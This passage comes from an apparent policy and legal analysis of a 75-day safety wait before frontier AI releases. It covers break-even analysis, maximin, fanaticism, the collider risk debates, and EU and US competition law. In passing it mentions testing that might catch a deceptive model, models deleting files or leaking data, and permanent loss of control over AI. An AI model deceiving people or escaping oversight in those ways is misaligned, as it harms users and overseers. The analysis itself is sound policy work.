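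Break-even analysis narrows a vague disagreement about AI risk. In the 22-person collaboration described earlier, the sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe was 0.12 per cent. If existential catastrophe means everyone's death, a sceptic with that estimate would have to believe that one wait removes almost a quarter of the danger for the wait to break even. A concerned participant with an estimate of 20 per cent would only have to believe that it removes one part in 700.

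Critics might call the final judgement a hunch, an objection that Sunstein takes seriously. The method works best when an agency can put a lower or upper limit on the benefit. If the wait were certain to remove at least 0.03 points, it would pass in the main case even if nobody could say how much more it removed. At present the plausible range starts at or below zero, so an agency can't tell from limits alone whether the wait passes.

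Sunstein's second suggestion is to compare the unknown benefit with one that already has an accepted value. The $10 million figure provides that comparison here. Where no comparison is possible, an agency should say what information is missing and what would have to be true for its rule to be worthwhile. For the wait, the conditions might be that one new model in 200 has a fault that would kill everyone, that 75 days of testing has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that existing tests miss, and that developers then fix six out of ten such faults. Multiplying these gives 0.03 percentage points, just above the break-even figure. These numbers are invented, but evaluators could investigate the second number by planting faults in models and seeing how many the extra testing finds.

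In an article on financial regulation, Sunstein concedes that break-even analysis is not a full cost-benefit analysis, because it lacks an important quantity. Its advantage is that readers can see which quantity is missing.

### The dismal theorem

Cost-benefit analysis may fail altogether if extreme outcomes are likely enough. Statisticians say that a distribution has a *fat tail* when extreme values are more likely than a bell curve would predict. Share price changes have a fat tail, unlike the heights of American men, most of whom are within a few inches of the average and none of whom is nine feet tall. Phillips-Robins (2022) notes in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* that the largest monthly rise in an American share index between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3 per cent, whereas a bell curve with the same average and spread would predict a record of about 16 per cent.

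Martin Weitzman argued that our ignorance gives the probability distribution of outcomes fat tails. We estimate how widely outcomes vary from a limited number of past observations, so the true spread could be much wider than it looks. Allowing for this raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) gives a rough probability of 5 per cent that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and 1 per cent that it would do so by more than 20°C.

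As people approach having nothing, an extra dollar becomes enormously valuable to them. According to the dismal theorem, if its value rises faster than the probability of such poverty falls, the average loss is infinite. Taken literally, this implies that society should give up almost everything to reduce the danger.

William Nordhaus took the warning seriously but disputed how often it applies. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that its conditions are limited. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows why with a simplified version. Write *c* for consumption, and let *μ* measure how quickly extra consumption loses value, as in the Ramsey rule. When *μ* is above 1, the loss of satisfaction near zero is proportional to 1/*c*^(*μ*−1). Suppose the probability density near zero is proportional to *c*^*k*, where a smaller *k*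 means a fatter tail. The average loss is then finite only if

*μ* < *k* + 2

The loss is finite when *k* is 1.5 and *μ* is 2.5, but infinite when *k* is 1 and *μ* is 3.5, so a fat tail alone does not make it infinite. Freeman and Groom recommend a *μ* of 1.25, and at that value this version gives a finite loss for any *k* of zero or more. Weitzman's own version is more extreme because it gives the fat tail to the logarithm of consumption, which makes the loss infinite for any *μ* above 1.

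Nordhaus also disputes the assumption that having nothing is infinitely bad. If it were, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^20. But societies accept some tiny risks of ruin. The theorem also doesn't model any policy, and a danger that the 75-day wait can't affect shouldn't change the decision about whether to wait. Nordhaus examined past collapses in consumption and found no tail fat enough to produce the infinite result, although records of past economies are weak evidence about a technology that has no precedent.

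Valuing each life at $10 million limits the American loss to $3.4 quadrillion, so the loss in the break-even calculation is finite. Weitzman uses a similar cap and warns that the answer depends heavily on its level. For the wait, this dependence is at least easy to see, since doubling the value of a life halves the break-even reduction.

### Precaution and maximin

Some people would rather set the probabilities aside. The precautionary principle has many versions, including some in international law, but under most of them governments should act against a grave threat without waiting for reliable evidence of how likely it is. Under *maximin*, a more exact rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

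The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin with a choice between two gambles. In the first, you either win $100 or get shot. In the second, you either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second seems wiser. Gardiner defends maximin under three conditions from John Rawls: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains given up, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. He adds that the threat must be realistic.

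In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein relaxes these conditions for regulators. In his version, maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not itself cause extremely large losses. He thinks strong protective measures against AI can be reasonable when officials can't wait to learn more. A Lawfare article goes further, calling AI a prime example of a technology that needs a precautionary, maximin approach.

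The main objection is that precaution can be expensive. Sunstein imagines a society facing hundreds of possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many serious and likely dangers. If it spends heavily on eliminating even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the rest. The 75-day wait probably fails Rawls's second condition, because losing $0.95 trillion of output and perhaps thousands of patients is not a small sacrifice. Whether it meets Sunstein's looser test depends on how large a loss must be to count as extreme.

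Strict maximin also ranks waiting and not waiting equally, because the worst case for each is that everyone dies. Phillips-Robins makes this objection about pandemics, where no available policy rules out disaster. He adds that AI might cure terrible diseases as well as destroy humanity, so a rule against running grave risks may forbid both building AI and refusing to build it.

Sunstein and Phillips-Robins disagree about whether officials ever lack probabilities. Phillips-Robins argues that every decision reveals one. For example, somebody who takes the New York subway must think an attack that day very unlikely. Sunstein replies that we can also infer such beliefs from the behaviour of his two Labradors, and he seems right that this doesn't make the beliefs a sound basis for policy. But a regulator still has to decide, and one who rejects the wait on cost-benefit grounds is acting as if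 it removes less risk than the break-even amount, so knowing that amount is useful to both sides.

A range can also be enough. If officials know only that the wait removes between 0.03 and 0.3 points, the wait passes in the main case at either end of the range. If the range runs from 0.001 to 0.3, break-even analysis can't determine whether the wait passes, and there is more reason to use Sunstein's version of maximin.

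### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested comparing each option with what would have been best in hindsight. An option's regret is how far it falls short of that best choice, and *minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Unlike strict maximin, this rule can favour waiting even if everyone might die either way, because it includes the case where waiting would have saved them.

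The rule is very cautious when the possible loss is huge. Suppose the wait either achieves nothing or saves every American. Waiting when it achieves nothing brings a regret of $0.95 trillion, while failing to wait when it would have worked brings a regret of almost $3.4 quadrillion. The rule therefore favours any wait that costs less than $1.7 quadrillion, about 55 years of American output, however unlikely the wait is to work.

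A second objection is that adding an option nobody should choose can reverse the decision. Here are some invented scores for three policies:

| Policy | If AI is safe | If AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 10 | 0 |
| 75-day wait | 6 | 5 |
| Abolish all safety tests | 16 | −10 |

With only the first two policies available, the largest regret is 5 without the wait and 4 with it, so the rule selects waiting. If somebody then proposes abolishing all tests, the best possible score if AI is safe rises to 16. The largest regret becomes 6 without the wait and 10 with it, so the rule now selects not waiting, although neither policy has changed. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing a reckless policy.

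### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Ordinary expected-value reasoning can be just as extreme if the possible loss is large enough. If we use Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 future lives and value each at $10 million without discounting, the risk reduction needed for the wait to break even falls from 0.028 percentage points to about one in 10^19. Even with 10^14 future lives, it is about one in a billion. Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for letting a tiny probability of a vast gain or loss outweigh everything we know with reasonable confidence.

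Such reasoning doesn't clearly favour the wait. If there is also a one-in-10^18 chance that the wait causes extinction, perhaps by helping a careless rival, the same arithmetic implies that waiting is wrong. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small well enough to know which of the two is larger.

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. Phillips-Robins starts with the certainty of saving one life and compares it with a 99.999 per cent chance of saving a million. Almost everyone would prefer the second. Lowering the probability very slightly and raising the number of lives enormously again seems an improvement. After enough such steps, the chance of saving anybody is minute. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to explain which step was a mistake.

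One proposal is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. American courts have allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks as zero in some circumstances. But the threshold is arbitrary, and small risks can add up. Someone who ignores every risk below one in a million would dismiss 10,000 separate hazards of one in two million each, although together they carry a risk of about 0.5 per cent. Capping the value of an outcome also stops huge numbers from dominating, but an extra billion lives may count for almost nothing once the total is near the cap. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives have even worse implications.

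Phillips-Robins prefers to treat large claims with more suspicion. Suppose experience suggests that measures of a certain kind do little on average, with a typical variation of 10 lives either way. An analyst then claims that a new measure would save *x* lives, with a margin of error as large as the claim itself. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, combining the claim with past experience gives an expected saving of

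100*x* / (100 + *x*²)

A claim to save 10 lives leaves an expected 5 lives saved. A claim of 100 leaves about 1, and a claim of 1,000 leaves 0.1, so beyond a certain point the expected number falls as the claim grows. This fits the common-sense skepticism toward someone who promises to save billions. But the result assumes that past experience follows a bell curve. If it has a fat tail instead, large claims are discounted much less.

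Phillips-Robins also recommends that officials who rely on a tiny probability be able to make a plausible case for it in words. Counting only people now alive, the wait breaks even at a probability of one in 3,600. That is small, but governments and insurers routinely deal with smaller risks.

### The particle-collider debate

In 1999, physicists had to defend an experiment against a claim of this kind as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start a new particle collider. Some people feared that it might produce a "killer strangelet", a particle of exotic matter that would gradually convert the whole Earth into the same matter. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions, yet the Moon and the stars have survived. One group concluded that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below one in 50 million. The other group's most cautious limit, after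 a revision, was one in 100,000.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these limits by the world's population of 6 billion. The first limit allowed for an average of 120 deaths and the second for 60,000. Kent points out that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. These were upper limits, and the true risk may well have been zero, since the physicists also had good theoretical reasons to think a strangelet disaster impossible. But some of them had presented the limits as reassuring in themselves. The second group at first said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error, and dropped that language after Kent's criticism.

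Kent then asked what limit would match existing policy. British guidance on nuclear waste sought to keep the yearly risk below one in a million for accidents that would typically kill about five people. Scaling this limit to 6 billion deaths gives about one in 10^15 a year. To include future lives, Kent assumed that 10 billion people at a time live for 100 years each and that humanity lasts a billion years. That makes 10^17 lives, about ten million times as many as 6 billion, and lowers the limit to one in 10^22 a year.

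No developer could show that a frontier model meets either limit. The limits are also a poor guide to AI policy because they leave out benefits, a criticism that Kent partly accepts. A collider may lead to useful discoveries, but AI could prevent many deaths directly. Kent's advice on procedure is more useful for AI. He wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk before an experiment, and experts with no stake in it to join the assessment. Under the 75-day wait, that would mean setting the pass mark before testing begins and not letting the developer judge the results alone.

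The same argument arose over the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which critics feared would create a black hole. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) considers how an American court could decide whether to order a temporary halt. Under one common test, the plaintiffs must raise serious questions and show that they would suffer far more without the order than the defendant would with it. The destruction of the Earth easily meets the second requirement. Deciding whether the questions are serious is harder, because a judge can't check the physics and most qualified experts either depend on the field for their careers or fear for their lives.

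Johnson finds cost-benefit analysis too fragile to help. Richard Posner had estimated that the Brookhaven collider would bring $2.1 billion in benefits and cost $1.7 billion, with a one-in-a-million chance over ten years of a $500 trillion loss, for a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raised the benefits to $3 billion and lowered the value of each life from $50,000 to $35,000, which turned the loss into a gain of about $1.1 billion. Both sets of figures were largely guesses. The break-even figure for the wait also depends on guesses, but it shows how far each guess would have to change to reverse the decision.

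Johnson wants courts to examine how the experts reached their conclusions, not to calculate the danger. A judge can ask whether the underlying theory is new or changing quickly, whether the data or calculations could contain mistakes, whether group loyalty has discouraged doubts, and whether money or ambition has influenced anyone. The safety arguments about black holes give some reason for concern. Physicists first said that colliders were too weak to make black holes, and then that any they made would evaporate. They stopped relying on each argument after new theoretical work cast doubt on it.

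The chance that an expert is wrong can matter more than the expert's estimate. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its reasoning is flawed. If the risk would be one in 10,000 in that case, the overall risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. Johnson takes this reasoning from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, and concludes that courts should not take assurances of near-zero risk at face value.

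A court could put Johnson's questions to an AI developer that says its new model is safe enough to skip the wait. The methods for testing such models are new and change quickly, and many of the people who use them own shares in the company. The developer's lawyers could put the same questions to witnesses who predict a catastrophe, some of whom work for organisations that exist to prevent one. Judges would have better evidence if outside evaluators had already tested the model and the developer had no say in the evaluators' pay or next contract.

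## Meeting the competition-law test of who must benefit

A developer that skips the 75-day wait may eventually have to defend that choice in court. Developers that agree with each other to wait face a legal problem much sooner, because competition law treats agreements between rivals to compete less as suspect. Customers can switch to another developer if only one slows down, but if all of them slow down together, customers get products later and have no alternative.

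The developers then need a justification, and it matters who gains. A cost-benefit analysis can justify the wait if strangers gain $15 billion and customers lose $10 billion. European competition law doesn't allow this, because it requires that customers as a group end up no worse off. American courts may refuse to consider the safety gain at all.

### The four European conditions

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Some kinds, such as price fixing, are so plainly harmful that an authority need not examine their effects, and lawyers call these restrictions *by object*. For other agreements the authority has to show actual or likely harm. Article 101(3) lifts the prohibition if the companies can prove four things:

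1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in the agreement is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. The companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) explain how the Commission applies these conditions to agreements between competitors, and include a chapter on agreements that pursue sustainability. The Commission lists limits on innovation alongside price fixing as restrictions by object, which counts against the 75-day wait. But if developers show that the agreement mainly pursues a sustainability objective, and this raises reasonable doubt about whether it is harmful by its nature, the Commission assesses its effects instead.

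The European Commission will not do so for a disguised cartel. In 2021 it fined German carmakers €875 million for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. The wait does not limit protection in this way, because it sets a minimum and each developer can test for longer. It still slows innovation, so a careful lawyer would assume it needs an exemption.

The Commission also offers a "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards. Its conditions include that the process is open to all competitors, and that the standard either avoids a significant price rise or loss of quality, or covers no more than 20 per cent of the market. An agreement between frontier developers to wait before releasing models probably doesn't qualify, because their combined market share is far above 20 per cent and releasing models later looks like a loss of quality.

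### Whether AI safety is a sustainability objective

In the guidelines, sustainable development means that society can use today's resources without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs. The Commission's examples include climate change, human rights, resilient infrastructure, innovation and animal welfare. The list is open-ended and does not include AI safety.

A wait that prevents attacks on hospitals and power grids fits fairly well under resilient infrastructure. A permanent loss of control over AI would also leave later generations unable to meet their own needs. However, the definition begins with the use of resources, and the Commission wants to foster innovation, which the wait would delay. The wording can probably include AI safety, but developers would be relying on an argument the Commission has not endorsed in the guidelines.

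If this argument failed, the agreement could still be allowed, because the four conditions apply to every kind of agreement. The Commission also accepts requests for informal guidance on new questions. In July 2025 it told port operators that they could jointly buy electric container-handling equipment if they limited the sensitive information they exchanged, according to *Green Rules, Fragmented Fields* (Galli and Santoni, 2026). Developers could ask for a similar guidance letter before agreeing to wait.

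### Collective benefits, step by step

The Commission counts all direct and indirect customers of a product as consumers. For an AI model, these include subscribers, companies that build software on the model, and hospitals that buy that software. Consumers can benefit from an agreement in three ways. The product may work better for them, or they may value its effects on other people enough to pay for those effects. They may also share in *collective benefits*, which go to a wider group than the product's buyers, whether or not the buyers value them.

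Two of the Commission's examples show how it treats collective benefits. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of that benefit can count in favour of an agreement to sell the fuel. Most Europeans who buy clothes made of sustainable cotton don't live near the cotton fields, so the benefit to people who live there counts only so far as the buyers would pay for it.

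Developers who rely on collective benefits have to do four things.

**The benefit must be specific and supported by evidence.** Saying that the wait "makes AI safer" is too vague, because the Commission wants benefits that are objective, concrete and verifiable. It also asks for an estimate of their size. If nobody has the data for an estimate, other evidence may be enough, provided it shows a clear and more than marginal positive effect on consumers. Reports from public authorities and recognised academic organisations carry particular weight. The wait is most likely to fail on this requirement, because nobody has measured how much risk it would remove.

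Here too, the developers need to define the beneficiaries more specifically than "humanity". They might name everyone living in the EU during the years when the wait lowers the risk.

**The consumers must substantially overlap with the beneficiaries or belong to them.** The overlap is strong if the wait guards against a pandemic or an uncontrolled AI system, because those dangers reach customers along with everybody else. The Commission cautions in a footnote that substantial overlap is less likely when benefits are dispersed across a large section of society. That caution makes sense for a benefit that might miss the customers altogether, as with cotton, but it is a weaker objection to protection from a danger that customers can't avoid. The overlap is poor for narrower harms, such as an attack on a power grid in a country where the developers sell little.

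**The consumers' share of the benefit has to outweigh the harm to them.** In the invented example, cutting the risk by 0.04 percentage points was worth $400 to each American if the disaster would kill a tenth of the population, and $4,000 if it would kill everyone. The harm depends on which losses an authority counts. A 75-day delay costs a customer about $25 if they would pay $10 a month more for the newest model than for the previous one. If the authority also counts the slower growth from the break-even calculation, the cost is about $2,800 a person.

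| Disaster prevented | Customer's benefit | Outweighs a $25 harm? | Outweighs a $2,800 harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills a tenth of the population | $400 | Yes | No |
| Kills everyone | $4,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Kills everyone, 15 years from now | $2,570 | Yes | No |

These are American values, used for illustration. Counting benefits to eight billion other people would greatly change a cost-benefit analysis, but it wouldn't change the answer here, because those benefits don't compensate the customers.

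The last row is discounted at 3 per cent a year. The Commission accepts that benefits may arrive later than the harm, but it discounts them and expects them to be larger the longer customers have to wait. Future benefits count only to the extent that they will reach consumers in the market concerned.

The test excludes most of the people whom a long-term safety standard might protect. If the standard delays a better model, the customers who lose are those who would have bought it now. Protecting a child born in 2040 doesn't compensate them, even if that child will be a customer by 2060. So benefits to future generations don't count as a fair share for consumers, even though the Commission defines sustainability by those generations' needs.

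Benefits to future people can count indirectly if today's customers would pay to protect them. The guidelines mention consumers who accept a higher price to benefit society or future generations. Developers would need evidence of what their customers prefer, and surveys on the subject have the weaknesses described earlier.

### Is an agreement necessary?

The Commission starts from the view that each company should decide for itself how to pursue sustainability. It makes an exception where a company that acts first would lose business to rivals that don't. AI developers face the same problem, so the basic case for waiting together fits European law well.

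The details are harder to defend, because developers would have to show that no practicable, less restrictive measure would work, such as shared tests with no fixed waiting period. A wait that ends when a model passes demanding tests would be easier to justify than one that always lasts 75 days. Developers also cannot use an agreement merely to comply with the AI Act, because the Commission's position is that each company must meet its individual legal duties alone. An agreement has to achieve more than the Act requires, or meet those requirements faster or more cheaply.

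The benefit also depends on how many companies join the agreement. If only two of ten washing-machine makers gave up their dirtiest models, buyers could switch to the other eight, and the Commission would expect little reduction in pollution. Similarly, if only two of ten AI developers hold off on building a dangerous model, the others can still build it. But an agreement that covers the whole industry may eliminate competition. The Commission can accept such an agreement if the companies still compete vigorously on at least one important feature, and AI developers could compete on price, reliability and customer service.

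### Washing machines and chickens

Washing-machine makers obtained an exemption for a shared standard when the European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000) approved their agreement to stop making and importing the least efficient machines. The year in the title seems to be a mistake, because the text cites a regulation from June 1999 and the manufacturers' own summary, on the website of the European Economic and Social Committee (2004), gives the date as 24 January 2000.

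The companies had about 90 per cent of the European market, rising to 95 per cent as others joined. The machines they gave up made up 10 or 11 per cent of sales in 1997. It cost between €6.30 and €60 to improve a machine, or 1.2 to 11.5 per cent of the average selling price. Buyers would recover the extra cost from lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months.

The Commission also valued the pollution avoided. The manufacturers expected the agreement to cut emissions in 2010 by 3.5 million tons of carbon dioxide, 17,000 tons of sulphur dioxide and 6,000 tons of nitrous oxide. At the Commission's prices, those cuts were worth between €230 million and €360 million. The Commission concluded that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines, and that this would have given users a fair share even if they had saved nothing themselves.

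The 2023 guidelines are stricter, because a total gain to society is no longer enough. About 60 per cent of the value above comes from carbon dioxide, and much of the harm from carbon dioxide falls on foreigners and later generations. Without the carbon dioxide benefits, the remaining benefits would still be nearly three times the cost, if the Commission's ratio reflects the same mix of gases. Most European households owned a washing machine, so the agreement would probably pass today. Unlike that agreement, the 75-day wait could not also be justified by savings on bills.

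Dutch supermarkets, farmers and meat processors were less successful with a plan called the Chicken of Tomorrow, under which supermarkets would sell only chicken raised to higher welfare standards. In an analysis published in 2015, the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets used a survey to estimate that shoppers would pay an extra €0.82 a kilogram for the improvements, which would cost €1.46, and concluded that the plan would leave consumers worse off. Galli and Santoni call the case "instructive, if cautionary", because it shows both the usefulness and the limits of such calculations.

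The chickens' welfare counted only to the extent that shoppers would pay for it. Under the European guidelines, the welfare of people not yet born counts in much the same way.

The chicken case also bears on whether an agreement is necessary. In 2020 the Dutch authority reported that the supermarkets had since raised their standards separately, beyond what the rejected plan required. An opponent of a shared wait could argue that AI developers will also act without an agreement, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is some evidence for that. But a chatbot's customers can't see whether its developer tested the model before using it in research, the way shoppers can read a welfare label and choose the better chicken, and most of the benefit would go to other people anyway.

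### Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

National authorities differ on whether benefits to society as a whole can justify an agreement. Galli and Santoni compare the authorities' rules, and the table applies those rules to an AI safety agreement.

| Country | Aims covered | Whose benefits count | Help for an AI safety agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Ecological only | The general public, including people outside Austria | None |
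| Belgium | Environmental, social and economic | A group wider than the harmed customers, if it includes all of them | Some |
| Netherlands | Environmental, social and economic | Customers, but society at large for some agreements on environmental damage | Little |
| United Kingdom | Environmental only | Customers in the affected market and related ones, but all UK consumers for climate agreements | None |

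Austria has the most generous rule for the public. Since 2021, its cartel law has treated consumers as receiving a fair share of any benefit that contributes substantially to "an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy". The Austrian competition authority excludes social aims, so AI safety standards would not qualify unless the danger they addressed was ecological.

The Dutch competition authority can accept an agreement that does not fully compensate customers if the agreement addresses environmental damage and efficiently helps to meet a sustainability requirement or a concrete policy goal. It approved a plan by Shell and TotalEnergies to jointly market carbon dioxide storage under the North Sea, finding that the benefits to customers and society exceeded the loss of competition. British officials count benefits outside the affected market when they assess climate change agreements,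 but neither the British nor the Dutch exception covers AI.

Belgium's guidelines of April 2026 are the most useful to developers. The Belgian authority has already accepted a plan with a social aim, which was to bring banana workers' pay closer to a living wage. Its guidelines confirm that the beneficiaries overlap enough with the harmed customers when they include all of those customers and other people too, as they do with the wait. The guidelines also require stronger proof when a benefit is indirect and the harm is large, and both are true of the wait.

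These differences would matter less than they seem to. An agreement between frontier AI developers would affect trade throughout the EU, so national law could be neither stricter nor more lenient than Article 101. Whether the law counts benefits to customers or to the whole population also makes little difference when nearly everyone is a customer. LexBlog makes this point about energy, where the average benefit to a buyer is close to the average benefit to the population, and AI is approaching the same level of use. LexBlog also criticises the European and British approaches for counting only benefits to their own consumers. This limit would be a problem for AI developers too, because much of the protection from safety standards goes to people elsewhere.

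### An exception for rules in the public interest

Developers might avoid the consumer test by relying on an older line of European cases, which don't require customers to receive a fair share of the benefits. Under these cases, a body that regulates a profession or a sport can restrict competition without breaking Article 101(1) if the restriction is necessary to achieve a legitimate aim in the public interest and proportionate to that aim.

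Two football cases in July 2026 clarified the exception. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The regulations of the German Football Association (DFB)* (2026) confirmed that the exception can cover a federation's rules on outside companies. A week later, in a case on FIFA's rules for players' agents, the court held that FIFA could rely on public-interest aims even though no government had given it the task of pursuing them, as White & Case's *Three football cases before the CJEU* explains. The exception doesn't cover purely economic aims or any restriction by object.

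A standards body that set testing requirements for AI could argue that it is in the same position as FIFA. An agreement among developers to delay their own research is less likely to qualify, because a competition authority may treat it as a restriction by object.

### American law and the engineers' case

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals as illegal *per se*, including those that fix prices, divide customers or restrict output for its own sake. The parties can't defend such an agreement by showing that it had benefits.

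Judges examine most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show harm to competition. The defendants can answer that the agreement also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff may reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Critics of the 75-day wait would call it a restriction of output, while its defenders would call it a technical standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason.

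Defenders of shared safety standards must still contend with *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument without asking whether it was true. It held that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, and that companies can't defend an agreement by arguing to a court that competition itself is harmful, though they can make that argument to Congress.

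This makes the wait harder to defend, because the usual reason for a shared standard is that competition pushes each developer to take too little care. The European Commission accepts that argument as a reason why an agreement may be indispensable, but an American court could treat it as an admission that the agreement is meant to limit competition.

### The dispute of 2026

Amodei asked the US government in September for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). That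 will be hard to prove from speeches alone, because American courts require evidence that rivals made an agreement, not just that they hold the same opinion.

Current and former officials were sceptical of a waiver. A law-firm article on Mondaq collects their replies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." His predecessor, Lina Khan, said AI has no exemption from existing laws. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought the existing rules could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the same division, argued that companies need no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it.

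Much of this reassurance is about sharing information. In 2014 the two agencies announced that companies could generally exchange technical details of cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq explains that developers could probably share reports of incidents and model weaknesses in the same way. Agreeing on release dates or the pace of research is riskier, because companies compete on both. The officials' replies are therefore more reassuring about a shared incident database than about the 75-day wait.

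The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needed special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes their answers without names or numbers. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. Another preferred regulation to any agreement, arguing that the major developers had shown they lack the incentive to protect the public.

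Guidance would give developers limited protection because it only describes how the agencies plan to use their own powers. Courts may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. Private plaintiffs, including a developer's subscribers, can still sue for three times their losses, so a developer deciding whether to join the wait would have reason to worry more about lawsuits from its subscribers than about Woodward.

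### Is safety part of the product?

If safety is a feature of AI products, a shared standard can improve what customers buy, and both EU and US competition law can count that in the standard's favour. A business wants a model that won't delete its files or leak its data, but it can't easily test for this before buying, so a common standard may give customers more confidence and increase sales. The European Commission recognises that buyers may undervalue benefits they find hard to assess. American courts accept that safety standards can help competition when they give customers useful information about a product.

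The opposing view is that the worst dangers have little to do with the product. A pathogen that someone designs with an AI model kills people whether or not they subscribe to it. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts argued that weighing this kind of safety benefit against lost competition is beyond the agencies' expertise and arguably contrary to the engineers' case. The expert feared that if safety can justify a restriction, so can whatever social or economic aim is fashionable at the time.

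Both views are partly right about the wait. Testing may expose a deceptive model before it corrupts the next product, which would make that product better for its buyers. But preventing a catastrophe is worth far more than a better chatbot, and most of that value goes to people outside the market. European law can count the part that goes to customers. In the United States, developers would be wise to justify an agreement by the better product alone and leave the wider benefits for legislators to consider.

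### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Ferguson's moat is a barrier to new competitors, and established companies have built such barriers from safety rules before. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring faced competition from plastic pipe. A private association was about to vote on a proposal to allow plastic pipe in its model code, which many local governments adopted as law. The steel companies, which said plastic was a fire hazard, recruited some 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its meeting. It failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the largest of the companies, Allied Tube, could not escape antitrust liability by presenting this campaign as political lobbying.

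*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, since even a standard proposed in good faith may suit the leading developers.

A waiting period is a less obvious barrier to newcomers than an expensive test or a licence. It applies when a developer has a much stronger new model, so it restrains the leaders first and may let a challenger narrow the gap. The greater danger is that the leaders will compete less with each other, and an authority should look for this even if no newcomer complains.

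An agreement's terms give some evidence of its purpose. FIFA's rules barred agents from approaching a player who had an exclusive agent until the last two months of that agent's contract, while the existing agent could renegotiate at any time. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice rules on whether FIFA’s rules relating to agents* (2026) describes this as an undue advantage. A safety standard that exempted models already in use but made new competitors wait would seem to give existing developers a similar advantage.

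The washing-machine agreement is a better model. Any manufacturer could join, the technology was available to all, and outsiders remained free to sell inefficient machines. Each company reported its sales to an independent notary, who gave the others only the totals. An auditor could similarly confirm that each developer had observed the 75-day wait, without revealing what the developer was building or when it planned to release it.

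### When the law requires the wait

Most of these difficulties disappear if a legislature makes the wait compulsory. Each developer then waits because the law requires it, and there is no agreement to justify. In Europe, companies aren't liable under Article 101 for an agreement that public authorities compelled them to make. The legislature can also count benefits to anyone it chooses, including strangers and people not yet born, without showing that today's customers are no worse off overall.

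European companies remain liable for anticompetitive agreements if a government merely urges them to cooperate and leaves the decision to them. In 1940, the US Supreme Court similarly rejected oil companies' argument that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support prices. President Trump's signature on the White House Accord alone would therefore not protect developers who went on to agree on a waiting period.

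American developers may lobby together for a law. The Supreme Court has protected this from antitrust claims since 1961, even when the companies hope the law will hurt their rivals. Amodei's call for legislation is therefore legally safer than a private agreement on the same 75 days.

A badly written statute could bring the problem back. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a North Carolina dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, had no immunity when it ordered other businesses to stop whitening teeth. The board was a state agency, but the state did not actively supervise it. A state that let a committee of AI developers decide how long the wait should last would run the same risk. The wait also wouldn't excuse agreements on other matters. If developers in Europe jointly decided how much of the cost of the wait to add to their prices, they would be fixing prices, even if the law required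 the wait.

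## Arguing from the rights of present and future people

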